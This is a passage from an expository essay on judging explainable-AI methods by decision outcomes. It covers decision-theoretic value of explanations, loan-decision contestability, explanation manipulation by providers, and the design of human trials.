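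These estimates can be unreliable because every X-ray is unique, so an ideal agent fitted to past cases could match each image to its outcome and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues prevent this by grouping similar cases and checking that the agent does about as well on cases they held back. The benchmark is then the best anyone could do knowing only a case's group, so a doctor who looks at the X-ray itself has more information and might beat it.

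### Why the ideal agent needs no explanation

The paper's central result, Proposition 1, is that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal agent who already has the features and the model's output:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without knowing the true state, then A is at least as useful as B for every possible decision. Guo and colleagues apply this twice. An agent with the features and the output can compute the explanation, since a feature attribution or a counterfactual is a calculation on them, so adding the explanation cannot raise their value. The agent can also ignore the explanation, so adding it cannot lower their value either, and the value must be the same with or without it.

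In the biopsy example, a heat map might highlight the finding on the X-ray. The ideal agent has already seen the finding and used it to put the chance of disease at 65 per cent, so the highlighting gives the agent no reason to change that number. By the same reasoning, the model's output adds nothing for an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs.

Anyone who expects such an explanation to help must therefore believe that people use the available information imperfectly. This is plausible, and Guo and colleagues describe two ways it can happen. A misinformed doctor gets a blurred version of the signal, perhaps because she often overlooks the finding. Highlighting it may help her see it. A misoptimising doctor has the right beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps because she is short of time. An explanation that fits what she knows about the disease gives her a quick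 reason to think the output is correct.

Both doctors need some prior knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how X-ray findings relate to disease has nothing to compare the heat map with, so the heat map can't help her judge the output. She would need an explanation that directly stated how likely the output is to be right. In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave such statements of uncertainty out of explainable AI.

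### What people know already, and what they do differently

The attainable gain of 0.06 applies to a doctor who doesn't use the patient's file, but most doctors use some of it. Guo and colleagues therefore define a human-complementary value as how much an ideal agent would gain from the file if it already knew the doctor's decision.

Suppose a doctor working without explanations notices the finding in half the patients who have it and biopsies those 60 people. Of these, 39 are ill, so the biopsies score 39. Her decisions not to biopsy the other 240 patients score 120, which brings her average to 159/300, or 0.53. An ideal agent who saw only her decisions could do no better than copy them. If it also had the file, it would average 0.56. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.03, half the original gain, because the doctor already achieves the other half on her own.

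An earlier version of the paper gives figures for estate agents who estimate house prices. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material cut the ideal agent's average percentage error by 24.2 points. When the ideal agent already had a person's estimate, the same information cut the error by only 9 points.

Both of these values are calculated for an ideal agent. The third, the behavioural value, is real people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, and estimating it takes a controlled experiment. If a doctor who biopsied nobody starts to biopsy two in three of the patients with the finding, her score rises from 0.50 to 0.54. The behavioural value is 0.04, two-thirds of the attainable gain. The remaining 0.02 means the file still contains useful information that she isn't using, so a better explanation or better training might help.

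The behavioural value can be negative if an explanation misleads people. It can also exceed the attainable gain. For example, a cautious doctor who biopsies everybody might score 0.30. If the explanation raises her score to 0.54, its behavioural value is 0.24, four times the attainable gain. But a memo telling her to stop doing biopsies would have raised her score to 0.50, so only the last 0.04 comes from telling patients apart. Researchers who report only the improvement could credit the explanation with gains that a memo could produce, which is why Guo and colleagues also compare people's final scores with the baseline and the benchmark.

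### Two existing experiments and a simulated audit

Guo and colleagues apply the method to data from two earlier experiments. In both, a decision scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

In a study by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some explanations highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the model. Others showed two similar reviews, one that the model had labelled the same way and one that it had labelled differently. As a control, a fake explanation highlighted ten words at random. If people did as well with random highlighting as with real explanations, the benefit would have to come from something other than the reasons shown, perhaps from reading more carefully.

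In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. They saw a model's prediction with important words highlighted. Either human experts or the model chose the words. The model highlighted words for its top answer, for its top two answers, or for a mix of the two that varied by case.

Both reanalyses have the same problem with grouped data. Guo and colleagues warn that people in an experiment should see the same grouped signals as the ideal agent, because otherwise they could outscore it, but the participants in these experiments had read whole reviews. The deception data also lacked the explanations that participants saw, so Guo and colleagues generated new ones using the original instructions. The gap between participants and the benchmark therefore roughly indicates how much information the participants missed.

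The audit task is closer to accountability. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. In each test case, one of the two, picked at random, continued a piece of text, and an auditor had to decide whether it was the toxic model. If each model is equally likely, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. The auditor might also see an explanation from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into distinct patterns called features. The autoencoder had 8,192 units. A language model described its features in plain words, and the auditor saw between one and five of the most important ones.

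The auditor was also a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the task can't show how people would use the features. In the paper's appendix, only the instructions that come with the features include a sentence telling the auditor that it is a security analyst. That sentence could account for some of any difference in accuracy with and without the features.

Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, uses this audit to argue that the task sets the ceiling on performance, which is the same for every explanation method. An explanation, she writes, can only help people extract information that is already in the model's inputs and outputs. That is true when there is one known model. But the auditor is trying to find out which model this is, and two models could produce the same sentence with different features active inside them. If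 the features come from the model under audit, even an ideal auditor might learn something from them that the text doesn't reveal. In that case, the auditor can't compute the explanation from the input and output, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply.

### Training explanations to improve decisions

Developers can train a system to write explanations that lead to better decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, where the task was to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text.

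First, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements about whether a text was written by a human or an AI. With each text, they saw hints about what to look for from leading language models, which are good at this task themselves. With these hints, the volunteers were right 51.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. They recognised 61.2 per cent of the human texts but only 41.2 per cent of the AI texts.

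Shu and colleagues then trained a simulator to predict what a person would decide after reading a given text and hint. It correctly predicted 71.0 per cent of individual decisions on texts it had not seen. Because people disagree, even a perfect forecaster who didn't know who was answering could have predicted only about 72.9 per cent. They used the simulator to train a language model, rewarding it for hints that made a correct human decision more likely. In a randomised experiment with real people, those who saw the model's hints were right 63.7 per cent of the time. That was 8 to 12 per cent better than with hints from other training methods, including one that rewarded the model for its own correct answers and one that rewarded hints another AI preferred.

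The difference between 63.7 and 51.3 does not measure the behavioural value, because the 51.3 comes from the earlier data collection, whose volunteers also had hints, and not from a group in the experiment. But the comparison between training methods is randomised, and it supports the main claim that an explanation can suit a model or get a high rating from a judge without helping people decide.

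The experiment also shows that explanations can improve task performance without supporting accountability. Hints are rewarded for leading people to the truth, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer. This is harmless when someone is trying to spot AI-written text. But if a bank trained its explanations the same way, loan officers might become more accurate while refused applicants received reasons that had played no part in the model's estimate.

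### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) also proposes judging explanations by their use, but it considers more than accuracy. The paper is about interpretability, research that tries to explain how neural networks behave. It calls this research actionable if the findings guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability itself. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the finding.

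They rate work on concreteness, meaning how precisely researchers specify the action, and on validation, meaning how good the evidence is that the action works. A remark that some result "could inform safety research" rates low on both. A method for editing a model that beats ordinary retraining in tests rates high on both. They believe the field rewards such work too little. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

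Orgad and colleagues' list of people who might act on an explanation includes developers, doctors and ordinary users, as well as policymakers and auditors, who need summaries of a whole system to enforce rules. For this last group, the test is whether a method lets regulators and safety teams do things they could not do before, such as audit a system for risks or verify that it lacks some dangerous mechanism, at a lower cost than halting its use. Orgad and colleagues admit that verifying an absence is still largely unsolved. They also accept that exploratory research has value before anyone knows how to use it.

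This lets us count a regulator's decision to open an investigation because of an explanation, which an accuracy score for loan officers would miss. But an explanation can also change decisions for the worse, as it would if it led doctors to biopsy only the patients without the finding. The validation requirement is meant to catch such cases, and how well it does so depends on how carefully researchers define success.

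Hullman replies that a task such as detecting whether a model was trained on toxic data could be defined in a dozen ways, depending on what the auditor sees, how common toxic training is and how the researcher scores mistakes. She adds that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. In the biopsy example, a doctor told to find as many cases as possible would biopsy everybody. The doctor would find all 90 cases but receive the worst score in the table for following the instructions exactly.

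The two proposals are compatible, since a regulator's decision can have actions, states and a utility like any other decision. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) takes a step in this direction by giving each purpose of an explanation its own performance measure. For example, when developers use explanations to improve a system, the measure is the improved system's performance, which may mean its accuracy, robustness or fairness.

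### Whether accountability can be a utility

Guo and colleagues claim that their method fits any use of an explanation where a true state of the world can be defined and someone is uncertain about that state when the decision is made. They don't apply these conditions to accountability in the paper, but a good deal of accountability meets them.

For example, an appeals panel might have rules that forbid refusals that depend on an applicant's postcode. The panel sees the model's output and a feature attribution, but not the applicant's file. The true state is whether the model would have approved the application without the postcode, which somebody could establish by running the model again. The panel doesn't know the answer, so the case meets both conditions.

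Suppose that 20 of every 100 refusals depend on the postcode. Without explanations, the panel's most accurate policy would be to uphold every refusal, which would be right 80 times. The attribution shows a large deduction for postcode in 25 cases. Because attributions are approximate, only 15 of those 25 refusals depend on the postcode, and so do 5 of the other 75. If the panel reopens the 25 and upholds the rest, it is right 85 times, so the explanation is worth 0.05 correct decisions per case.

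Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because the bank has inputs that the panel lacks, so the panel cannot compute the attribution itself. Even an ideal panel of outside reviewers would therefore gain from the explanation, whereas loan officers can gain from one only if they use their information imperfectly.

The panel might also care more about some mistakes than others. Suppose upholding a forbidden refusal does 3 units of harm and needlessly reopening a proper one does 1. Upholding everything then does 60 units of harm per 100 cases, while following the attribution does 25. The explanation prevents more than half the harm, although only a quarter of the mistakes. So a utility function can express the view that wrongs done to applicants are especially serious.

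Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use real credit records to model a larger case of this kind, in which a lender's scoring system uses more than 500 features and a regulator with different priorities sees only a simple summary of it. Left alone, the lender would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator restricts the lender using a summary of the system's average behaviour, the gap falls to 0.9 points. When the summary concentrates on the variables most closely related to group differences, the gap almost disappears. Making the lender use a simple, transparent model narrows the original gap by only 1.0 point and makes predictions considerably worse. The results show that the best explanation depends on what the reviewer is worried about, but they come from a model of how lenders and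 regulators behave, so a real regulator might not do as well.

The lender in that model can't tamper with the summary, but in practice the bank often writes the explanation. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), a provider that wants to hide something can influence the explanation through its choice of method and settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and, for some methods, the data used for comparison. If the bank found settings under which the postcode never showed up, the panel couldn't use the 100 explanations to tell the cases apart. It would again be right only 80 times, so the explanations would be worth nothing to it.

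Being accountable for a decision can also change the decision maker's own utility. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision maker who suffers an extra penalty for mistakes made against an algorithm's advice, for example because overruling it triggers an audit. If wrongly refusing a good applicant carries a loss of 2 and lending to someone who defaults carries a loss of 3, a loan officer should lend when the chance of default is at most 2/(2+3), or 0.40, which matches the bank's threshold of 0.60 for repayment. If the officer also faces a personal penalty of 3 for a default after the model advised refusal, the cut-off in those cases drops to 2/(2+3+3), or 0.25. An officer who puts the chance of default at 0.30 after a reassuring interview will then follow the model's advice and refuse the loan, even though 0.30 is below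 the original cut-off.

In this model, having to answer for a decision makes it worse because the penalty is lopsided. If the bank penalised every kind of mistake in proportion to its cost, the cut-off would return to 0.40. McLaughlin and Spiess instead suggest that the algorithm withhold its advice in some uncertain cases so that people use their own information.

A reader commenting on Hullman's blog post argues that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably avoid a black box that is more accurate than she is, because its accuracy would be a poor excuse if something went wrong. An explainable system with slightly worse results might do more good because she would be willing to use it. This still fits the framework if researchers count the scans on which doctors refuse to use the more accurate system.

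Another reader's example is harder to fit into the framework. An AI counsellor advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. It explains that the physics department mistreats women, and she enrols out of indignation. Measured by regret, the explanation has made her decision worse. But it has also changed what she wants to achieve, which the framework treats as fixed. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover explanations that reveal a badly specified decision. The earlier version of the paper also acknowledges that explanations may play very different roles in which decision theory is poorly equipped to value them.

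The duty to give reasons fits worst, because the bank that decided correctly but stayed silent had no uncertain fact to discover. It knew that it had given no reasons, and if it owed them, it owed them to every refused applicant whatever the state of the world. Some questions about how well a bank performs the duty do have a true state that researchers can test, such as whether the stated reason affected the output or whether the applicant can understand it. But whether the bank owed the applicant a reason at all is a moral or legal question, and no data set of past cases contains the right answers.

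A decision theorist could answer that utility can include anything people care about, so the bank should add a bonus, λ, each time it gives a proper explanation. This is possible if giving reasons counts as one of the bank's actions, but it requires a value for λ. The explainable cancer screening system described earlier missed four more cancers per 1,000 patients than the opaque one. If a missed cancer counts as a loss of 1, the explainable system is better whenever λ is more than 0.004 per patient. An experiment can measure how many cancers each system misses, but it can't determine λ. Someone who sees the duty to explain as a limit on what institutions may do would say that it shouldn't be assigned such a value at all.

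## What an explanation lets a person contest

A duty to give reasons may be hard to measure, but an applicant refused by a bank also wants an explanation to help her find out whether the bank made a mistake and, if so, get it corrected. Researchers can test this part of accountability once they define what counts as a mistake and what evidence would prove one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) attempt both in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

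### When a refusal is wrong

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish what it should ideally decide, what it should decide on the facts it collects, and what it does decide:

- The **normatively correct** decision is to lend if the applicant would in fact repay (y = 1) and to refuse if she would not (y = 0). Nobody knows which is true when the bank decides.
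- The **epistemically correct** decision depends on the applicant's true facts, x, and on p(x), the real probability that somebody with those facts repays. The bank sets a risk threshold, τ, and should lend if p(x) is above it.
- The **actual** decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability and on the facts in the bank's files, either of which may be wrong.

In symbols, with 1 for lending, 0 for refusing, and marks over the letters for the bank's versions of the model and the facts:

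$$d^* = y \qquad\quad d(x) = 1 \text{ if } p(x) > \tau \qquad\quad \hat d(\tilde x) = 1 \text{ if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, which would suit a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. If 100 applicants each have a real repayment probability of 0.77, the bank refuses them all, although about 77 would have repaid. All 100 refusals are epistemically correct, but about 77 are normatively incorrect. The threshold therefore determines how many good applicants the bank will turn away to avoid defaults, which Freiesleben and colleagues regard as an ethical choice. They don't evaluate that choice and judge the bank by its own standards, so "normative" in their sense refers only to the bank's aim, whether or not that aim is just.

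Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right and tries to become a better risk, while someone who contests it thinks she is already a good enough risk. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that the two usually need different information. Recourse advice has to concern things people can change, such as debts, whereas a complaint of discrimination concerns things they mostly can't, such as race or age, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

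### A misrecorded salary

In an invented case, an applicant earns €41,000 a year, but a clerk has typed €31,000. The model puts her chance of repaying at 0.77 and the bank, whose threshold is 0.80, refuses her. With the correct salary the estimate would be 0.84. The bank might send her any of these:

| What she receives | Content | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With debts of €6,000 instead of €11,000, the estimate would have been 0.81 | Pay off €5,000 and apply again |
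| Feature attribution | Average estimate 0.82; salary −0.06; debts −0.03; years at her address +0.04 | Suspect that her salary is too low for this bank |
| List of the data used | Salary €31,000; debts €11,000; nine years at her address | Compare it with her payslip and find the error |

The counterfactual is true, but it would lead her to spend €5,000 on a problem she doesn't have. If the bank had instead told her that it would have lent at a salary of €36,000, she would have known its record was wrong, because she earns more than that. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. They point out that such errors are more or less random, so no method of choosing counterfactuals is guaranteed to pick the one that reveals them. It is easier for the bank to ask the applicant whether her record is correct.

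The attribution comes closer to revealing the error because it draws her attention to salary. Some displays also print the recorded value beside each score. She would find the error with one of those, but the score would have contributed little.

Even the list does not show whether the error changed the decision. If the correct salary had raised the estimate only to 0.79, the bank would still have refused her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to have "what-if access", a limited number of chances to run the model on other inputs. She enters her true salary of €41,000 and gets 0.84, which is high enough for approval. If the model decides correctly on true facts, and she can prove her salary, then the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The bank could reject this conclusion only by questioning its own model.

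### Explanations combined with intuition

In other cases the data are right and the model is wrong. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how explanations could help people challenge the model. A description of a model's rule doesn't establish whether the rule is good, and people usually judge that by intuition. For example, someone who learns that a model favours applicants who ask for larger loans might find this absurd and object.

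Selbst and Barocas think people can use intuition to identify obviously good and obviously bad rules, but not to judge rules that are merely strange. Some strange rules are valid patterns nobody would have guessed, and finding such patterns is much of the reason for using machine learning. A tool that makes a model readable does not help people judge strange rules, because they can read a rule and still not know whether it is reasonable. Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under, so that outsiders can at least judge how much care they took.

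Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even sound intuitions may show that a model erred without showing which decision was wrong. They trained a decision tree on German credit records. It refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted her had she asked for 1,382. She could object that nearly identical applications should get the same decision, or that asking for more money should not help. Even if she is right on both counts, the error might be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344. The bank can accept both objections and reply that it should have refused her at either amount.

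This tree was deliberately crude. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, but approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate, since 70 per cent of the borrowers in the data were good risks. Contradictions this glaring would probably be rarer in a model a bank would want to use.

A toy example in the same paper extends the argument to other explanations. Applicants differ only in a score between 0 and 1, which equals their real chance of repaying, and the threshold is 0.50. The model's estimate of that chance rises twice as fast as it should up to a score of 0.50, then falls back towards zero.

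| Score and real chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Lend | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |

The applicant at 0.20 receives a counterfactual showing that the model would have lent to her at 0.26. Two applicants this similar should get the same decision, but the model is right to refuse her and wrong to lend at 0.26.

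At 0.60, LIME gives the score a negative weight, meaning that a better score lowers the estimate when it should raise it. The estimate is indeed wrong, since it should be 0.60. The decision to lend is still correct, as it is for everyone within 0.10 of this applicant. A conflict of this kind proves that the model's estimates are off only if LIME's average squared error in fitting the model is smaller than the variance that the suspicious input contributes to LIME's own estimate.

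Anchors, a related tool, looks for a condition that is enough to determine the model's decision in nearby cases. For the applicant at 0.55, it could report that everyone who scores between 0.25 and 0.75 gets a loan. Anyone who knows that applicants below 0.50 should be refused can see that this is a bad rule. It produces a wrong decision at 0.49, but not at 0.55.

Freiesleben and colleagues arrange these findings in four levels, with the strongest grounds for reversing a decision at the top:

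| Level | Meaning | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision is wrong about whether this person would repay | Facts the model never considered |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision is wrong given this person's true facts | Wrong data; equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly for somebody similar | A counterfactual or Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
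| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for somebody similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

If the bank's data are correct, an epistemically contestable decision is also somewhere contestable, and the model is therefore somewhere inaccurate. Neither inference holds in reverse. Because most models are wrong somewhere, a bank concedes very little by admitting that a decision is somewhere contestable or that its model is somewhere inaccurate.

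### Evidence that can overturn a decision

The misrecorded salary is an example of wrong data. Freiesleben and colleagues describe two other kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal, and both are harder to use.

One is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but differ on particular people. This is predictive multiplicity. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 would lend to her. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong about her, and if lending is correct, 70 are. So the chance that a model drawn at random is wrong about her is at least 30 per cent:

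$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \;\ge\; \min\{P(\text{lend}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}$$

Buijsman objects that one can always find some model that would accept the applicant. This objection has less force here because Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to draw the models at random from its normal training process, without looking at the applicant's details, so neither side can pick one that suits it.

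The evidence is weaker than its place in the table suggests. A 70 to 30 split shows that her case is doubtful, but the majority result is still refusal. A bank that reversed every such refusal might well make more mistakes than before. The bank would need a rule for how much disagreement is too much, which the theorem doesn't provide. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because 100 models trained on the same flawed records can all make the same mistake.

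The other kind is overruling evidence, a fact the model never used. A student accused of using AI in an essay might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant might show a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a theorem that, if the bank's probabilities are accurate, considering more facts never increases the average number of normatively incorrect decisions.

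As stated, the theorem is guaranteed to hold only at a threshold of 0.50. Suppose 200 applicants look identical to a bank, each with a 0.85 chance of repaying. The bank's threshold is 0.80, so it lends to all of them, and 30 default. Then it learns a new fact that divides them into 100 people with a 0.95 chance of repaying and 100 with a 0.75 chance. It lends to the first group, where 5 default, and refuses the second, where 75 would have repaid. The number of incorrect decisions rises from 30 to 80. But a threshold of 0.80 implies that a default is as bad as four wrongful refusals, and by that measure the total harm falls from 120 to 95. So there is still a case for hearing new evidence, provided that errors are weighted by the harm they do rather than simply counted.

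In practice, applicants will submit the facts that help them and omit the rest, which does not quite satisfy the principle of total evidence. The bank also has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that it matters and an employee has to judge whether she is right.

### Grounds for a review

These demands are high because Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision. Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which information supports contestation if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. The fact that the applicant would have received the loan if she had asked for 38 more easily meets this standard, even though the review might uphold the rejection.

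Counterfactuals are also stronger evidence of discrimination than of error. If an employer's model would have selected a candidate for an interview had he been white, its dependence on race is itself wrong, however likely he was to do the job well. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections like this one, so their theorems don't count against it.

The difficulty is finding the right counterfactual. Suppose a model invites candidates who score at least 80 to interview, and a woman who is not white scores 77. Changing her race or her sex in the file would add 2 points each. She would get an interview only if both were changed, so someone who tested each characteristic separately would see no change in the decision. With three protected characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each characteristic has only two values.

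Counterfactuals can also show a person which other facts are worth raising. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Once he knows that his diet drove the prediction, he can explain why the pattern doesn't apply to him, though only because he knows some medicine.

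For these reasons, Huang and Grote would let people ask a model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier appeals. Mittelstadt and colleagues called for more interactive explanations in 2019, also to make decisions easier to contest. With enough queries, however, somebody could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, so the bank has to limit the number of queries, and an applicant who gets five questions may waste them all. Case workers would help her choose, but they are expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much an institution should have to pay.

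### How much one explanation reveals

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study what an outsider can learn about a model from a single explanation. Their definition starts with all the models the bank might be using, given what the outsider already knows. Some of these would produce the output the applicant received. Of those, some would also produce the explanation she received. The explanation is informative if this last set is less flexible than the one before it:

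$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Here R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit labels assigned by coin toss to *n* random cases. If the explanation does not lower R, the outsider has learnt nothing useful about how the model treats other cases.

If a model is a straight line, its output and slope at one point determine the whole line, so an explanation that gives the slope is fully informative. If the line may also have tiny, steep ripples, the slope at that point might reflect only a ripple. The explanation is then no longer informative, even though the model is nearly the same.

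Günther and colleagues prove similar results for popular methods. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the outsider knows a limit on its depth. The same is true of an Anchors rule with exceptions, but a rule without exceptions is informative even for very deep trees. An ordinary counterfactual, which gives one point where the decision changes, is uninformative when the range of possible models is wide. It becomes informative with a guarantee that no closer point would change the decision, but the tools used in practice search by rough methods and can't provide one.

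These results hold whether or not the bank is honest, and even if the tools compute every explanation perfectly, so better software would not help. The bank could help by disclosing more. It could state how simple its model is, or attest that the explanation changes only slightly between similar applicants.

An explanation that is "uninformative" in this technical sense can still be useful. The counterfactual about a salary of €36,000 would be uninformative because it reveals only one point of a possibly very complicated model. It would still have shown the applicant that the bank had her salary wrong. The definition concerns only what she learns about the model, and she was checking a fact about herself. The results are a bigger problem for an auditor who hopes to infer from one applicant's explanation how the bank treats everybody else.

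### When the bank chooses the explanation

The bank may not want her to find the error. In the salary case, it could truthfully send her either the counterfactual about debts or the one about salary, but only the one about salary would lead to an appeal. Huang and Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking."

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* attributes the problem to the task of explanation itself. An algorithm uses a coarse and incomplete representation of the world, which limits the terms any explanation can use. Even within those limits, there is no single true explanation against which an examiner could check the others. A provider's choice of method and settings can therefore produce explanations that nobody can contest, even if the provider isn't trying to fool a particular method.

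Requiring the bank to give the main reason for its decision would not solve this. Huang and Grote note that even if race is not the main reason for a rejection, an applicant who would have succeeded if he were of another race still has a complaint. Letting applicants choose the questions takes away some of the bank's discretion.

The evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend can also be manipulated. They assume that the bank wants to get its decisions right, and they don't say who should supply the evidence when it doesn't. A bank could, for instance, train its 100 comparison models so similarly that they rarely disagree. The list of data seems the hardest to manipulate, because the applicant can check it against her own documents. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already entitle her to the list.

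### Planting errors

A researcher can find out which explanations help by planting errors. She starts with files whose contents she has verified and treats the model's decision on the true facts as correct. In some files she changes one entry so that the model refuses a person it should accept. Volunteers play the refused applicants. Each gets the true facts about their applicant and, at random, one type of explanation or none. They can appeal to a panel that doesn't know which files she altered.

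She should count how many planted errors the volunteers find, how many the panel reverses, and how many correct refusals it reverses by mistake. Invented results for groups of 200 refusals, 40 of them with planted errors, show why she needs all of these numbers:

| | Errors found | Errors reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 160 |
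| Attribution | 14 | 10 | 6 | 164 |
| List of data and what-if access | 34 | 30 | 6 | 184 |
| Attribution, lenient panel | 14 | 30 | 60 | 130 |

The last two rows have the same number of reversed errors, but the lenient panel reversed many of them without anybody knowing what was wrong, and it also overturned 60 correct refusals. A researcher who reported only the number of errors reversed would rate the two equally.

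Typing errors favour the list of data, so a fair test also needs other kinds of mistakes. The researcher could make the model penalise certain postcodes, which an attribution might reveal better than a list would. She could also put a decisive fact in the dossier but leave it out of the model's inputs. To test errors in the model's estimates, she would need simulated applicants, because she can't know real applicants' true chances of repaying.

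She could also repeat the experiment with somebody else choosing the explanations. This person may send any true explanation the method allows, and earns a bonus for every appeal that fails. If the volunteers then find far fewer errors, the method depends on the goodwill of whoever operates it, and a regulator should not rely on it in a dispute.

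## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers rarely test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, reported a human study. The search may have missed studies that used other terms, and some of the 18,254 papers probably made no claim about helping people. But the 128 may not all have measured decisions, since a human study can consist only of people rating how much they like an explanation.

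A common substitute is plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new XAI methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Researchers often calculate plausibility without showing the explanation to anyone. They measure how closely it matches the regions of an image that people have already marked as important.

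Suppose a radiologist has marked a shadow on an X-ray. A heat map that highlights the shadow scores well on plausibility even when the model's diagnosis is wrong, and it then gives a doctor a convincing reason to accept the mistake. If the model relied instead on a hospital label in the corner of the image, an accurate heat map would highlight the label and score badly. Plausibility is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation helps anyone decide, which has to be tested in a trial.

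### Which comparison isolates the explanation

A full trial measures performance under four conditions. The numbers here are invented:

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Loan officer alone | 70 |
| AI alone | 80 |
| Officer who sees the AI's output | 77 |
| Officer who sees the output and an explanation | 79 |

Only the last two rows isolate the explanation, which is worth 2 correct decisions. A researcher who compared the last row with the first would report a gain of 9, but 7 of those came from the output. For complementary performance, the comparison is with the better of officer and AI alone, and the result is a loss of 1. With *P* for performance, H for the human, A for the AI and E for the explanation, the three comparisons are:

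$$P_{HAE}-P_{HA}=2 \qquad P_{HAE}-P_{H}=9 \qquad P_{HAE}-\max(P_H,P_A)=-1$$

The relevant figure is 2 for a bank deciding whether to buy explanation software, and −1 for a bank that cares only about accuracy and is deciding whether to involve officers at all.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a map of the parts of the scan that mattered most to the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, because the neurosurgeons went through the conditions in sequence.

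A trial also has to include cases in which the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and it is a serious one. If the advice is always right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy.

Even with a fallible AI, total accuracy can stay the same when explanations change how people respond to its advice. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, officers follow it in 72 of those 80 and overrule it in 8 of the other 20, so they get 80 right. With explanations, they follow it in 76 of the 80 but overrule it in only 4 of the 20, and still get 80 right. The explanations have made the officers more likely to follow the AI, but no better at telling good advice from bad. To detect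 this, researchers need to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

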